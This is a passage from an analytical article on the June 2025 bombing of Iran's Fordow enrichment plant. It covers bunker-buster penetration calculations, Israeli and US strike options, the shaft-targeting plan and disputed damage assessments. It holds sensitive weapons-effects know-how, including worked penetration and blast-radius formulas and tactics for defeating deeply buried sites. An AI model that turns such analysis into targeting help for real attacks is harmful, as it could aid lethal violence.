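$D$ is the length of the bomb's path in metres, $m$ its mass in kilograms, $A$ its cross-section in square metres and $V$ its speed on impact in metres a second. $N$ describes the nose and is close to 1 for a fairly sharp one. $S$ describes how easily the ground gives way. It is about 8 for silty clay and 1.3 for weak rock. For other rock, Young calculates it from the strength of an unbroken sample in psi, $f$, and a quality factor $Q$ that runs from 0.1 for very poor rock to 1 for perfect rock:

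$$S = 12\,(f\,Q)^{-0.3}$$

Many common rocks, including granite and limestone, average more than 90 megapascals in strength, according to Schiff. Rock with a strength of 100 megapascals (14,500 psi) and few cracks ($Q$ = 0.9) has an $S$ of 0.7.

For an MOP with 27,000 kg per square metre, an $N$ of 1 and a speed of 340 metres a second, the mass term is about 1,267 and the speed term is 309.5. The bomb therefore travels about 7.06 metres for each unit of $S$.

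| Ground | $S$ | Depth | Average deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silty clay | 8 | 56 m | about 100 g |
| Weak rock | 1.3 | 9 m | about 640 g |
| Strong rock, few cracks | 0.7 | 5 m | about 1,200 g |

The clay result is close to the Air Force's figure of 200 feet. The result for strong rock is less than the bomb's length of just over 6 metres, so the tail would still stick out of the mountain.

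Several calculations suggest that the Air Force's number refers to soil. The National Research Council's smaller ideal bomb, at 500 metres a second, would reach 79 metres in silty clay, 12.8 in weak rock and 7.5 in medium rock. Brumfiel applied the equation to the MOP in NPR's *Why America's giant bunker-busting bombs may have failed to reach their target* (2025) and got up to 80 metres in silty clay but only 7.9 in medium rock; a faster impact would account for most of the difference from the table. Schiff used an older equation and concluded that the Air Force's number must refer to soil.

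In a July 1996 test, an American penetrating warhead on a rocket sled went through 11 feet of reinforced concrete, which the Federation of American Scientists equates to over 100 feet of soil. At that ratio, 200 feet of soil corresponds to about 22 feet of concrete, or 6.7 metres. By Young's formula, the MOP would penetrate 5 to 6 metres of 5,000 psi concrete. The claim that it can penetrate 61 metres of such concrete is about ten times too high.

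Even if the bomb went twice as deep as the table shows, it would reach only 10 metres in strong rock and 18 in weak rock. Young puts the equation's error in rock at 20% with very good data, and as much as 100% when the quality of the rock is little more than a guess. The National Research Council reports tests in which weapons went up to 50% deeper than predicted. Highly fractured rock, with a $Q$ of 0.2 instead of 0.9, only raises the strong-rock result from 5 metres to under 8. To reach 60 metres in strong rock, the bomb would have to hit at about 3,800 metres a second, which is eleven times the speed of sound and far outside the range of the tests.

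Most of the other simplifications overstate how deep the bomb would go. The equation assumes that the case stays in one piece and the bomb travels straight. Using the lower weight from the markings would reduce the estimated depth by 7%, and assuming a blunt nose would reduce it by perhaps another 14%.

Young's equation predicts only where the bomb stops. Its main omission is the explosion's effect on the rock below, including how much of the shock from two and a half tonnes of explosive reaches a hall 70 or 80 metres further down. Raymond Jeanloz of the University of California, Berkeley, who worked on the National Research Council's study, told NPR that such shocks fade quickly in rock, and Brumfiel noted that Fordow's position under the ridge probably maximised this protection.

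### Two bombs in one hole

An attacker can get deeper by dropping a second bomb where the first one fell, because the first explosion breaks up the rock and broken rock is much easier to penetrate. Young gives excavated rubble an $S$ of 2 to 4, which would let an MOP travel 14 to 28 metres, compared with 5 metres in intact strong rock. The bomb's guidance is accurate enough to make this worth trying. Williams wrote that the MOP could hit "the same exact target repeatedly", and a RUSI analyst quoted in Scientific American thought it would probably take several impacts at one aiming point to have a good chance of getting into the plant.

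But rubble left in the hole gets in the way of the next bomb. Unless each explosion throws most of it out, the third and fourth bombs have to pass through a longer and longer column of broken rock, and by the same arithmetic they too would stop after 14 to 28 metres. Broken rock still packed in place is probably harder to get through than the loose rock Young had in mind. So a series of hits could bring the explosions a good deal closer to the halls, but there would probably still be solid rock in between.

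This is why planners were so interested in Fordow's ventilation shafts, which Iran had already cut through the rock above the halls. A bomb that enters a shaft meets little resistance until it hits a wall or the bottom. Even if it explodes partway down, the blast has an open path towards the hall. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) calls the shafts Fordow's structural weak point, and the United States eventually aimed at them.

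A shaft is still a difficult target, because the attacker needs to know where it runs underground, what covers it, and whether bends or blast doors protect the bottom. An accurate plan of the site therefore helps more than a bomb that penetrates a few metres deeper.

### What Israel could do alone

Israel had no bomb in this class and no aircraft to carry one. The Congressional Research Service's report lists two types of penetrating bomb that the United States had sold Israel. The 2,000-pound GBU-27 can get through more than 6 feet of reinforced concrete, and the GBU-28 can get through at least 20 feet of concrete or 100 feet of earth. Planners thought one or two GBU-28s would be enough to shatter the reinforced roof of the underground Natanz plant, but they would do little more than damage the surface of the mountain above Fordow.

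Israel carries its heavy bombs on fighters. In 2012 it had 25 F-15Is, its most capable strike aircraft, and attacking just Natanz, Isfahan and the reactor at Arak would probably have taken all of them, in a force of about 100 aircraft. The fighters would have had to refuel on the way because of the distance, and analysts expected Israel to get only one chance. By June 2025 Israel was bombing Iran day after day, so it was no longer limited to one attack, but its bombs were no bigger than in 2012.

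Israel could still attack everything around the halls. A penetrating bomb can wreck a tunnel entrance, but only if it hits precisely and at the right angle. A ballistic missile descends too steeply to do this. In February 2012 Charles Robb, a former senator, and Charles Wald, a retired Air Force general, proposed giving Israel 200 GBU-31s, which would do little or no more damage than a GBU-28 but were more likely to hit.

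Another option was to cut the electricity, which had apparently just worked at Natanz. This was harder at Fordow, because the plant drew so little power that a few generators inside the mountain could run it. An attacker would have to disable those as well as the outside supply, and even then the halls would be intact and ready for new centrifuges.

Sending people in was the option most likely to destroy the halls themselves. Williams describes an Israeli plan, which Israel had shared with Obama administration officials, to land commandos by helicopter, fight their way inside and blow up the site. Explosives placed in a hall would not have to penetrate any rock, but the soldiers would have to get past the defenders and the blast doors, then escape from deep inside Iran. Williams nevertheless considered some form of sabotage an "underappreciated option", with a high likelihood of success and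 the lowest risk of a wider war. That seems optimistic for a commando raid, where failure would leave Israeli soldiers dead or captured in Iran.

Williams also discusses nuclear weapons, which Israel has never admitted to having. A small one could release many times the energy of an MOP. She warns of catastrophic humanitarian and environmental consequences, and of damage to the alliances that Israel's forces depend on.

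### The argument before June 2025

*Osirak Redux?* (Raas and Long, 2007), the best-known early study, was written without knowledge of Fordow. It concluded that Israel could attack Iran's nuclear sites with at least as much confidence as it had in 1981, when it bombed Iraq's reactor. Whitney Raas and Austin Long were doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and their plan used 50 F-15s and F-16s, as The Register's *MIT eggheads plan Israeli airstrike on Iran nuke factories* (2007) reported. They argued that precision weapons could now reliably destroy deeply buried targets without nuclear warheads, so the main limit was knowing where the targets were.

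Fordow undermined that argument, because its location was public from 2009 and the difficulty was getting through the rock. Long returned to the question in Tablet's *Can They?* in November 2011 and judged that a strike had become harder but would probably still succeed.

American officials were less confident about Israel's chances. In January 2012 Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said air strikes that would seriously set back Iran's programme were "beyond the capacity" of Israel. A month later General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that Israel could delay Iran by perhaps a couple of years but that some targets were probably out of its reach. According to one report, a senior Israeli commander had told the cabinet in September 2011 that Israel could not hit the programme "in a meaningful way".

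The United States also had doubts about its own bomb. DTRA began work on the MOP in 2004 and flight-tested it from 2008 to 2010, and the Air Force then took it over and ordered 20. In January 2012, Entous and Barnes reported that Pentagon planners did not think it could yet destroy Iran's best-protected sites. Initial tests had been discouraging, and a former senior official said a tactical nuclear weapon might be the only military option against Fordow.

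The Pentagon had spent about $330 million on the bombs and wanted $82 million more to improve them. But in a passage of the same report, reproduced in Truthdig's *Note to Iran*, officials said the MOP could already do enough damage. They did not necessarily disagree with the planners about physics, because functional defeat does not require collapsing the hall. An analyst told the Washington Post at the time that there were "good outcomes short of destroying" the hall, such as hitting entrances, air shafts, and power and water systems.

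The improvements followed in 2013. Entous and Barnes reported in *Pentagon Redesigns "Bunker Buster" Bomb to Combat Iran* that American officials had shown Israeli leaders secret video of an earlier version hitting its target and explained what had changed since. They wanted to convince Israel that it could leave Fordow to the United States.

That September the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, reported that the MOP was "capable of effectively prosecuting selected hardened, deeply buried targets". Its annual report went further, calling the modified weapon adequate for every target on the current list. This is the best official evidence in the bomb's favor, although the list is secret and "prosecuting" a target can mean less than destroying it. The two live drops behind that year's assessment had the narrower purpose of testing how the bomb behaved with its satellite navigation jammed.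 Faulty electrical connections in the aircraft's equipment aborted two other attempts. The publicly known upgrades are to guidance and fuzes, which makes it easier to hit the same spot repeatedly and time the explosion well. They don't change the bomb's weight or width, so a single MOP should penetrate solid rock about as deeply as before.

Twelve years later, the doubts resurfaced in the White House. On 18 June 2025, Axios' *Trump presses aides on whether bunker-buster plan to bomb Iran will work* (2025) reported that President Trump had not yet decided to strike, partly because he was unsure about the bomb. Other outlets carried a more detailed report from the Guardian. According to The Irish Times' *Trump caution on US involvement linked to doubts about 'bunker buster' bomb* (2025), advisers had told Trump that MOPs would effectively eliminate Fordow, but he did not seem fully convinced.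 According to Newsquawk's *US President Trump wants to strike Iran only if the US can*, two defence officials told the Guardian that the question had been a matter of "deep contention" at the Pentagon since the start of Trump's term. The officials had attended a briefing on the possibility that only a tactical nuclear weapon could destroy the plant. Iran International's *Trump not convinced GBU-57 can destroy Fordow nuclear Site* attributes the warning to DTRA, the agency that had spent years working out how to attack the plant.

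These officials were anonymous, but after the strike, people familiar with the intelligence also told the Associated Press that earlier assessments had predicted that the underground halls might survive, as Fortune (2025) reported. Caine told senators that the United States had not used the bomb on the tunnels at Isfahan because they were too deep for it, according to a CNN report that Dawn carried.

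The people who expected success had a better case than the penetration equation suggests. That equation was fitted to single shots into undisturbed ground, so it is of little use for predicting the effect of many bombs aimed at the same few points. An attacker could target shafts that Iran had already dug and set each bomb's fuze individually, so no single bomb had to pass through 80 metres of rock. The centrifuges were also fragile, and a shock too weak to crack the ceiling might still destroy them. Those who expected success also had evidence that outsiders lacked. According to The National's *Pentagon details US strike on Iran nuclear sites* (2025), Caine spoke of "hundreds of test shots" and many full-size drops on realistic targets, all meant to defeat this one site.

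Almost all of the evidence for that case is secret and comes from the organisations that built the weapon and planned its use, which weakens it. A test target in New Mexico is also only as realistic as the planners' knowledge of the mountain in Iran. *Pentagon Office That Designed Bombs for Iran Strikes Can't Say* (2025) reported that more than two weeks after the strike, top officials at DTRA still could not say whether the bombs had gone deep enough.

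## How was Fordow attacked in June 2025?

Israel attacked Fordow on 13 June 2025, the first day of its campaign, but did not breach the underground halls. Saudi Gazette's *Iran confirms damage at Fordow and Isfahan nuclear sites after Israeli airstrikes* (2025) reported that Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, admitted to limited damage and said none of it was structural. Three days after the attack, Grossi told the IAEA's board that the agency had seen no damage at the site. Israel had probably aimed at the surroundings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S., Israel Attack Iranian Nuclear Targets* says Israel hit Fordow's missile defences and appeared to leave the plant unscathed.

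On 13 June Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would adopt "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material out of an inspected site. The next day Kamalvandi said that Iran had moved a substantial amount of equipment and material out of Fordow before the attack, according to Bernama's *Israeli Strike On Fordow Nuclear Site Caused Minor Damage, No Radiation Leak* (2025).

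He had an obvious reason to play down what Israel had achieved, and his claim about equipment is hard to believe. The plant had more than 2,000 centrifuges running at the end of May, and inspectors were inside it on 10 June. Uranium is much easier to move than centrifuges. Albright and Faragasso point out in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* that taking centrifuges apart and transporting them is complex and slow, and may damage them.

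### Trucks at the portals

On 19 June a satellite owned by the American imagery company Maxar photographed 16 cargo trucks on the road to Fordow's tunnel entrance. By the next day most had moved about a kilometre away. Other trucks and several bulldozers were near the entrance, with one truck beside the main portal. When Maxar released the images on the night of the American strike, many people concluded that Iran had emptied the plant just in time.

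TWZ's *Iran's Fordow Nuclear Site Likely Sealed Up Before B-2 Strikes* made a good case that the crews were mainly filling the tunnels with earth. Most of the vehicles were dump trucks, which are better suited to moving soil than delicate machinery. Images taken after the strike show the tunnel entrances packed with dirt, some of which appears to have been blown outwards, so it was probably there before the bombs fell. Iran also had reason to plug the tunnels, since the earth would slow commandos and help contain an explosion or a leak. On 18 June, Axios had reported that Israel was telling the Trump administration it might attack Fordow "with humans".

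Iran could have removed something from Fordow before sealing the tunnels. Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute, who studies Iran's nuclear sites from satellite images, agreed that Iran had filled the entrances, but noted that if it could run convoys of trucks in daylight, it could also have driven uranium away. Albright went further, telling Brumfiel and Hurt (2025), in *Satellites show damage to Iran's nuclear program*, that trucks were "apparently hauling stuff away" and that one would assume the enriched uranium had gone with them. Two days later, he and Faragasso also raised the opposite possibility, that Iran had thought Fordow invulnerable and was bringing valuable items in.

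According to ThePrint's *Post-US strike satellite images show 'severe damage' to Fordow, but experts disagree*, a senior Iranian source told Reuters that most of the 60% uranium had gone to an undisclosed location before the attack. But President Trump wrote that the vehicles belonged to concrete workers covering the tops of the shafts, and that nothing had left because it would have been too heavy and dangerous to move, as Good Morning America reported. That reason is wrong for the uranium at least, since by Albright's account the containers for 60% material fit easily into a car.

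Satellite images can't show what a truck is carrying. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the IAEA still assessed in November 2025 that Iran had not moved its enriched uranium away from Isfahan, Fordow and Natanz, but the agency was also relying on satellite images. Fordow may not have held much of the uranium, since Lewis thought most of the 60% stockpile was in the tunnels at Isfahan.

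TWZ also speculated that the sealing may have helped bring on the American attack by making a ground raid harder and leaving the MOP as the main option. But Trump was already weighing the bomb on 18 June, the day before Maxar photographed the trucks.

### The night of 22 June

The American bombers took off at about midnight on Friday 20 June, Washington time. Some flew west over the Pacific as a decoy, which only a handful of planners and leaders knew about. Seven others, each with a crew of two, flew east for 18 hours and refuelled several times. General Caine gave these details at a press conference on 22 June, transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025).

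More than 125 aircraft took part, including dozens of tankers and several flights of fighters. The fighters flew ahead of the bombers near Iran to look for interceptors and missile batteries. They used decoys, and fired at possible air defences as the bombers approached Fordow and Natanz. Caine knew of no shots at the force on its way in or out. Iranian fighters stayed on the ground, and he thought the missile batteries had not detected the bombers. He said Israel's campaign had helped the Americans choose their approach, but that Israel took no part in the strike itself.

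In Iranian time, the attack went like this:

- **About 00:30:** A submarine launches more than two dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles at surface targets at Isfahan.
- **About 02:10:** The leading B-2 drops two MOPs on Fordow, the first use of the bomb in combat.
- **By 02:35:** The other bombers have dropped twelve more, for a total of 12 on Fordow and two on Natanz. The Tomahawks arrive last, so that they do not give the bombers away.

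Caine put the total at about 75 guided weapons, of which the MOPs and Tomahawks made up roughly half. He did not itemise the rest, but many were presumably fired by the fighters at air defences.

Israel returned to Fordow a day later, on 23 June, and said it had struck access routes to obstruct them. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (6)* (2025) confirmed hits on roads near the underground plant and on one of its entrances. Images in the BBC's *Satellite images reveal new signs of damage at Iranian nuclear sites* show a crater on the road to a north-western tunnel entrance, at least two more near a tunnel opening on the southern edge, and a destroyed installation to the north. This was the simplest kind of functional defeat, intended to keep repair crews out. But by 28 June, according to posts by Albright that Firstpost quoted, Iran had already repaired the main entrance road and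 had excavators working above the shafts.

### Down the ventilation shafts

Caine explained the method on 26 June, at a second briefing with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. The transcript is in Iran Watch's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman* (2025). The United States had chosen two ventilation shafts as the way in, rather than trying to dig through the mountain from an arbitrary point on its surface, and had assigned six bombs to each shaft.

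Iran had tried to close the shafts with concrete caps in the days before the attack. The first bomb at each shaft was to break off the cap. The next four were to go down the main shaft at more than 1,000 feet (305 metres) a second and explode in what Caine called the "mission space". The sixth was a spare, in case an earlier bomb or aircraft failed.

Each bomb also had its own impact angle and heading, and its fuze needed precise timing. At 305 metres a second, a bomb falls 80 metres in about a quarter of a second, so a fuze error of a hundredth of a second moves the explosion by three metres.

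Four MOPs carry nearly ten tonnes of explosive between them. Caine said the main cause of damage inside was a mix of blast and overpressure "ripping through the open tunnels". Overpressure is the sudden rise in air pressure as a blast wave passes. A tunnel keeps the wave from spreading in every direction, so it stays strong over a much greater distance than it would in the open and can wreck centrifuges far from the shaft.

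Albright and Faragasso had reconstructed the attack similarly two days before the briefing. They laid Iranian plans of the site, captured by Israel and published by their institute, over satellite images of the craters. One group of craters lay over a ventilation structure that connects with a central hallway leading to the two main halls. The other was across the ridge, above the southern end of the hall where the centrifuges stood. An explosion there would send a blast wave down the length of the hall. The wave from the explosions at the ventilation structure would travel at right angles to it.

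The concrete caps gave Iran very little protection. The Institute for Science and International Security also reports that Iran had put concrete pads over the shafts before the attack, so the Pentagon is not the only source for them. Caine refused to give their dimensions but said the planners knew them. By the formula in the previous section, an MOP goes through 5 or 6 metres of ordinary structural concrete, and concrete poured a few days earlier has not reached its full strength. If the plan worked as Caine described it, the United States used one bomb to remove each cap.

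Caine's account is good evidence of what the planners intended, but weaker evidence of what happened underground. He said the bombs had hit their aim points and exploded, citing intelligence and the crews of the following aircraft, who saw the first explosions. The video he showed came from a test, because there was no camera inside Fordow. His description of the blast in the tunnels was based on modelling, and he left assessing the damage to the intelligence agencies, saying "we don't grade our own homework".

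### Twelve bombs, six holes

The United States dropped twelve bombs, but satellite images taken after the strike show six holes above the plant, in two groups of three. Decker Eveleth, an imagery specialist at the research organisation CNA, told Reuters that the bombers had dropped six MOPs and then six more in exactly the same spots. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* also concluded that two bombs had gone into each hole.

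Hegseth rejected this at the second briefing, saying the three holes in each group were vents, not points of impact. He said the first bomb at each target had taken off the cap and "the other five went down the center hole". Caine had just shown an image, which he dated to June 2008, of a main exhaust shaft with a smaller ventilation shaft on either side.

The two versions differ greatly in how much explosive hit each point, and the public evidence does not show which is right. Caine's first briefing fits the analysts' version better. He said that the leading B-2 had dropped two bombs on "the first of several aim points" at Fordow. The seven aircraft carried 14 bombs, two each, so the twelve dropped on Fordow came from six aircraft. If each aircraft dropped both its bombs on one point, they would have made six holes. The second briefing was far more detailed, and the Pentagon knew where it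 had aimed, but Hegseth was also trying to rebut reports that the strike had failed.

The clusters probably also explain some of the confusion in the press. The National reported after the same briefing that the bombs had gone down three ventilation shafts. Janes, the defence publisher, reported six MOPs on Fordow, which is the number used on one shaft. Analysts also disagreed at first about the second target. On 24 June Albright and Faragasso described it as an unknown service structure, but by the end of the month Albright was calling both targets ventilation shafts.

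Two bombs in one hole would still stop far short of the halls if they had to go through solid rock, so the analysts' version also works only if the holes were above openings that Iran had made.

### What the attackers had to know

Iran could seal the tunnel entrances, at least for a while, but a working plant needs ventilation. Before the American strike, the Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, had listed ventilation shafts, doorways and power generation as the parts of Fordow that an attacker could reach from above.

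Finding the shafts and learning where they led was the harder part. Caine said a colleague soon joined the Defense Threat Reduction Agency officer who began studying Fordow in 2009, and the two spent more than 15 years on this one target. They studied the geology, the rock Iran dug out and the origin of its building materials. They also tracked the equipment going in and out, and examined the exhaust shaft, the electrical supply and the environmental controls. So many PhDs worked on the simulations that the programme was at first the largest user of supercomputer time in the United States.

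The agency was already working on the MOP, as TWZ's *Everything We Just Learned About The GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator Strikes* points out, and Fordow shaped only its later development. Caine, by contrast, said that the officers set out to develop the weapon after realising that no existing one would do.

Some of the knowledge was available to anyone. The service structure above the southern end of the centrifuge hall was visible only briefly in late 2009, while Iran was installing it. Iran then covered it with earth, which hid it from later satellites, but the earlier images remained available on Google Earth. Albright and Faragasso found the structure in them sixteen years later. It was directly under the new craters.

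The plan also depended on the bombers meeting little resistance. To put several bombs into one shaft, they had to fly over the same mountain one after another and release each bomb at the right speed and heading. Nine days of Israeli bombing had made that much easier, and Iran never fired at the bombers.

An attacker who lacks any of this has a much harder job, even with the same bomb. Trevithick (2026), in *Trump's Threat To Strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain Bunker's "Front Door"*, considered a similar attack on a deeper Iranian tunnel complex near Natanz. He noted that it was not known whether Pickaxe Mountain had comparable shafts, and that the United States might not know exactly where the tunnels ran.

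## How badly was Fordow damaged, and why did the assessments differ?

The American strike almost certainly stopped enrichment at Fordow and probably wrecked most of the centrifuges. Nobody outside Iran has shown whether the halls are still standing. Official estimates in 2025 of how far the attack delayed Iran's whole nuclear programme ranged from a few months to many years. Much of the public dispute came from treating these separate questions as one. President Trump had already given a single answer on the night of the strike, when he said Iran's key enrichment facilities had been "completely and totally obliterated".

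### The leaked report

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, issued its first damage report on 23 June 2025, and CNN revealed it the next day. *Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran's nuclear program* (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025) described its contents, citing two people familiar with it. According to the report, the bombs had collapsed Fordow's entrance and damaged infrastructure but had not destroyed the underground part, and Iran's centrifuges were largely intact. An official also told NPR that damage to the centrifuges at Fordow was limited. The Washington Examiner's *US strikes only set Iranian nuclear program back by months, intelligence suggests* put the estimated setback at less than six months and reported that the DIA had worked from an assessment by Central Command, which runs American military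 operations in the Middle East.

The DIA itself treated the report as tentative. In Defense One's *US strike set back Iran's nuclear effort a few months* (2025), a senior DIA official called it "a preliminary, low confidence assessment" and said the agency had not been able to review the sites themselves. Analysts had written it within about a day, as Just Security noted, while a full assessment typically takes weeks. In American intelligence, "low confidence" means that the evidence is thin or fragmentary, not that the analysts think they are probably wrong.

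The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the DIA report "flat-out wrong". She said everyone knew that fourteen 30,000-pound bombs hitting their targets perfectly meant "total obliteration". Only twelve of them fell on Fordow, and she didn't account for the mountain above the plant, which was the reason for doubting the result. Hegseth and Trump were less categorical. According to Michigan Public (2025), a radio station that carries NPR's reporting, Hegseth said the report pointed to "moderate to severe" damage. Trump told reporters on 25 June that the intelligence was "very inconclusive" and that the damage could have been very severe.

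Vice President Vance used "obliteration" to describe the effect on what Iran could do next, whereas Trump had been talking about buildings and machines. In an interview on 23 June, Vance said the mission was a success even if Iran still had its 60% stockpile, as long as it could no longer enrich the uranium to 90% or make a weapon from it. "That is the obliteration of their nuclear program," he said. Examining the damage at Fordow cannot establish whether Iran could still do those things.

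The DIA worked with the FBI to find the source of the leak, which Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff called treasonous. The administration postponed a classified briefing for Congress from 24 to 26 June, and Mike Quigley, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said many in Congress believed the DIA's findings were the reason. In early July, American University's *What Damage Did the US Do to Iran's Nuclear Program?* (2025), an essay by a scholar of intelligence, warned that the White House might press intelligence leaders to support its position. On 22 August the administration fired the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Whatever the reason, his dismissal makes later American estimates harder to trust.

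There was at least one more full American review. NBC News reported in July that it rated Fordow as mostly destroyed and the other two sites as less badly hit. The main official statements of 2025 were these:

| Date | Who | Claim | Evidence offered | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June | President Trump | Key enrichment facilities "completely and totally obliterated" | None | No doubt expressed |
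| 22 June | General Caine | Severe damage and destruction at all three sites | First look after the strike | Too early to say what Iran had left |
| 22 June | Israeli military officials | Fordow seriously damaged but not destroyed | Not published | None stated |
| 22 June to 1 July | Iranian officials | At first "quite superficial" damage, later "significant and serious damages" | Not published | None stated |
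| 23 June | DIA | Setback of a few months; underground part of Fordow not destroyed | Central Command's assessment | Low |
| 25 June | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Fordow "inoperable"; weapons effort delayed by many years | Not published | None stated; delay lasts if Iran cannot get nuclear material |
| 25 June | John Ratcliffe, CIA director | Severe damage; key sites would take years to rebuild | "New intelligence", source secret | Called the intelligence credible |
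| 26 June | Grossi | Fordow's centrifuges "no longer operational" | Satellite images, the bombs' power, effect of vibration on centrifuges | No doubt expressed |
| 2 July | Pentagon | Programme delayed by one to two years, probably nearer two | Internal intelligence assessments | None stated |
| 17 July | American review reported by NBC News | Fordow mostly destroyed, other sites less so | Classified | None stated |
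| September | IAEA report | "Very significant damage" at Fordow | Satellite images and knowledge of the plant | "Expected" |
| 26 September | Grossi | "Almost all sensitive equipment" at Fordow destroyed | No new access | No doubt expressed |

Iran's statements changed the most. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said on 25 June that the facilities were "badly damaged", and a day later the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, claimed victory. An admission usually deserves more weight than a boast, and Iran had an obvious motive to play down the damage at first. But it also had a motive to admit it later, because an enemy that believes a plant is destroyed has less reason to bomb it again.

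### What outsiders could observe

American University's essay describes how analysts assess damage at sites they cannot visit. They compare photographs from before and after a strike, add readings from more specialised sensors, and try to reconcile these with reports from spies and intercepted messages. Such assessments have gone badly even when the targets were easier to observe than Fordow. During the first Gulf War, CIA officials and military commanders argued over how many Iraqi armoured vehicles air strikes had destroyed in the desert.

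Besides the six holes, satellite photographs of Fordow showed ashy debris over much of the site, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The holes show where the bombs entered but not how deep they went, and the debris shows only that material came up. Grossi told the UN Security Council that the craters pointed to penetrating bombs but that nobody could yet assess the damage underground, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Six Penetration Marks Found at Iran Nuclear Facility*. Albright was bolder on the day of the strike, saying in The New Arab's *Did the US destroy Fordow or just delay Iran's nuclear programme?*, "I would expect that the facility is probably toast." He was drawing on his long knowledge of the plant's layout as well as the pictures, which were not enough to support that conclusion on their own.

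Radar satellites can detect changes that photographs miss. Coherent change detection compares the radar echoes from two passes and marks where something has disturbed the surface. Interferometry measures whether the ground has risen or sunk, in good conditions to within centimetres. If a hall had collapsed, the slope above it might have sunk slightly, although 80 metres of rock can bridge a cavity and leave no sign on the surface. A research group at Lebanon's National Center for Remote Sensing used coherent change detection in July 2025 and interferometry in early 2026. *GEOAI February 2026 Newsletter* (GEOAI, 2026) announced the interferometry analysis but gave no measurements. It also warned that several other radar results in circulation looked questionable or did not explain their methods, so the public radar evidence has not settled how badly Fordow was damaged.

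Seismometers might do better, since they could give the size and timing of the explosions, and the collapse of a large cavity might produce its own signal. No seismic study of the strike appears to have been published. Mechonomic's *How to analyze GBU-57 results* (July 2025), a post on an unsigned seismology blog, complained that there was no open scientific analysis. Governments may well have the data. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, a comparison of the early assessments, suggests that American and IAEA analysts may have given more weight to satellite images and seismic readings, and Israel to human sources.

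### Spies, intercepts and models

Israel reportedly had agents in Iran during and after the strikes, and Trump indicated that some had already been to Fordow. Agents at the site could have looked at the holes up close or talked to people working there, but getting into the halls would have been much harder because Iran had packed the tunnel entrances with earth before the bombing.

Intercepted conversations have a similar weakness. The Washington Post reported on 29 June 2025 that the United States had overheard senior Iranian officials saying the strikes had done less damage than they expected. The White House replied that these officials could not know what had happened under hundreds of feet of rubble. That objection is fair, but it applies equally to any Iranian overheard saying the plant was ruined. People also reassure their superiors, and they may suspect that someone is listening.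 Ratcliffe's "new intelligence", which he said came from a historically reliable source or method, indicated severe damage. Outsiders cannot tell whether it was better than the intercepts without knowing what that source or method was.

The Pentagon based its account of what happened inside the mountain on computer modelling. In Reader Supported News' *What Satellite Images Reveal About the US Bombing of Iran's Nuclear Sites*, Lewis describes a model that planners use to calculate how much pressure the facility could take before everything inside was severely damaged.

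The War Zone's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator's Results From Iran Strike Will Inform Its Future* reports a 10 July account from officials of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which builds such models. They said that analysts had made only initial damage assessments and that a conclusive one would take "quite some time". The agency needed that assessment to check its models against what had happened, so the models could not yet serve as proof of the damage. The United States used the plan because the models predicted it would work. The satellite images do support the Pentagon's claim that the bombs hit where intended.

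### Did the halls collapse?

No official assessment in the table clearly states that Fordow's halls collapsed. The DIA thought the underground part had survived. According to CSIS, Israeli officials were unsure whether it had "suffered full structural collapse". The July review's phrase "mostly destroyed" could describe the rock or the equipment, and a plant can be "inoperable" without structural damage.

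A Defense Department official said in August that the bombs had probably not entered the centrifuge halls, according to a New York Times report summarised in Iran International's *Iran's centrifuges may have survived US strikes, NYT reports* (2025). This made a collapse look less likely. The plan had been to disable the equipment with shock waves, pressure and fire. Caine had said in June that the bombs were meant to explode in the "mission space", which many people took to mean the halls. The two accounts are consistent if he meant the shafts and passages connected to the halls, with the blast travelling from there into the halls.

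A rough calculation shows how much depended on those passages. Mechonomic gives a rule from underground nuclear testing for the distance at which an explosion damages hard rock:

$$R = 100\,Y^{1/3}$$

$R$ is in metres and $Y$ is the explosive energy in kilotons of TNT. The post puts the energy of each MOP at 5 tonnes of TNT, about twice the weight of its charge, which gives a radius of 17 metres. A bomb that stopped 10 metres into solid rock would be at least 70 metres above the halls, if the usual estimates of their depth are right. Even if all twelve bombs had exploded at the same point and moment, the radius would have been only 39 metres. Reaching 70 metres would take about 340 tonnes of TNT, nearly six times the energy of all twelve.

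The blog is unsigned, which makes it a weak source, but it uses the standard cube-root rule and a generous figure for the bomb. So the bombs could hardly have brought down the halls through intact rock. They could have caused a local collapse if they got far enough down the shafts, which depends on the shafts' shape. Experts told the Times that a straight shaft would have carried the force downwards, while a zigzag one might not have ended directly above the halls and might have shielded them.

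Mechonomic also argues that gas venting from a hole shows the bomb has not reached the cavity below. That follows if the bomb drilled its own narrow hole, which an explosion may seal. Venting is poor evidence at Fordow because an open shaft could let gas out even after a deep explosion.

The type of rock is also uncertain. Geologists cited by the Times said academic studies suggest the mountain contains ignimbrite, a rock formed from hot volcanic ash, which could have absorbed much of the explosion's energy. Volcanic tuff would have had a similar effect. Many accounts before the strike mentioned granite instead. By the penetration equation used earlier, softer rock would have let each bomb go a few metres deeper, but this would have helped the attackers little if the rock then absorbed the shock over the remaining 70 metres.

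### Do the machines still work?

The assessments do conflict on the condition of the centrifuges. People who had read the DIA report said it found that centrifuges were largely intact. Three days later, Grossi said that those at Fordow no longer worked. According to CSIS, he also thought it "extremely unlikely" that centrifuges had survived at any of the three sites.

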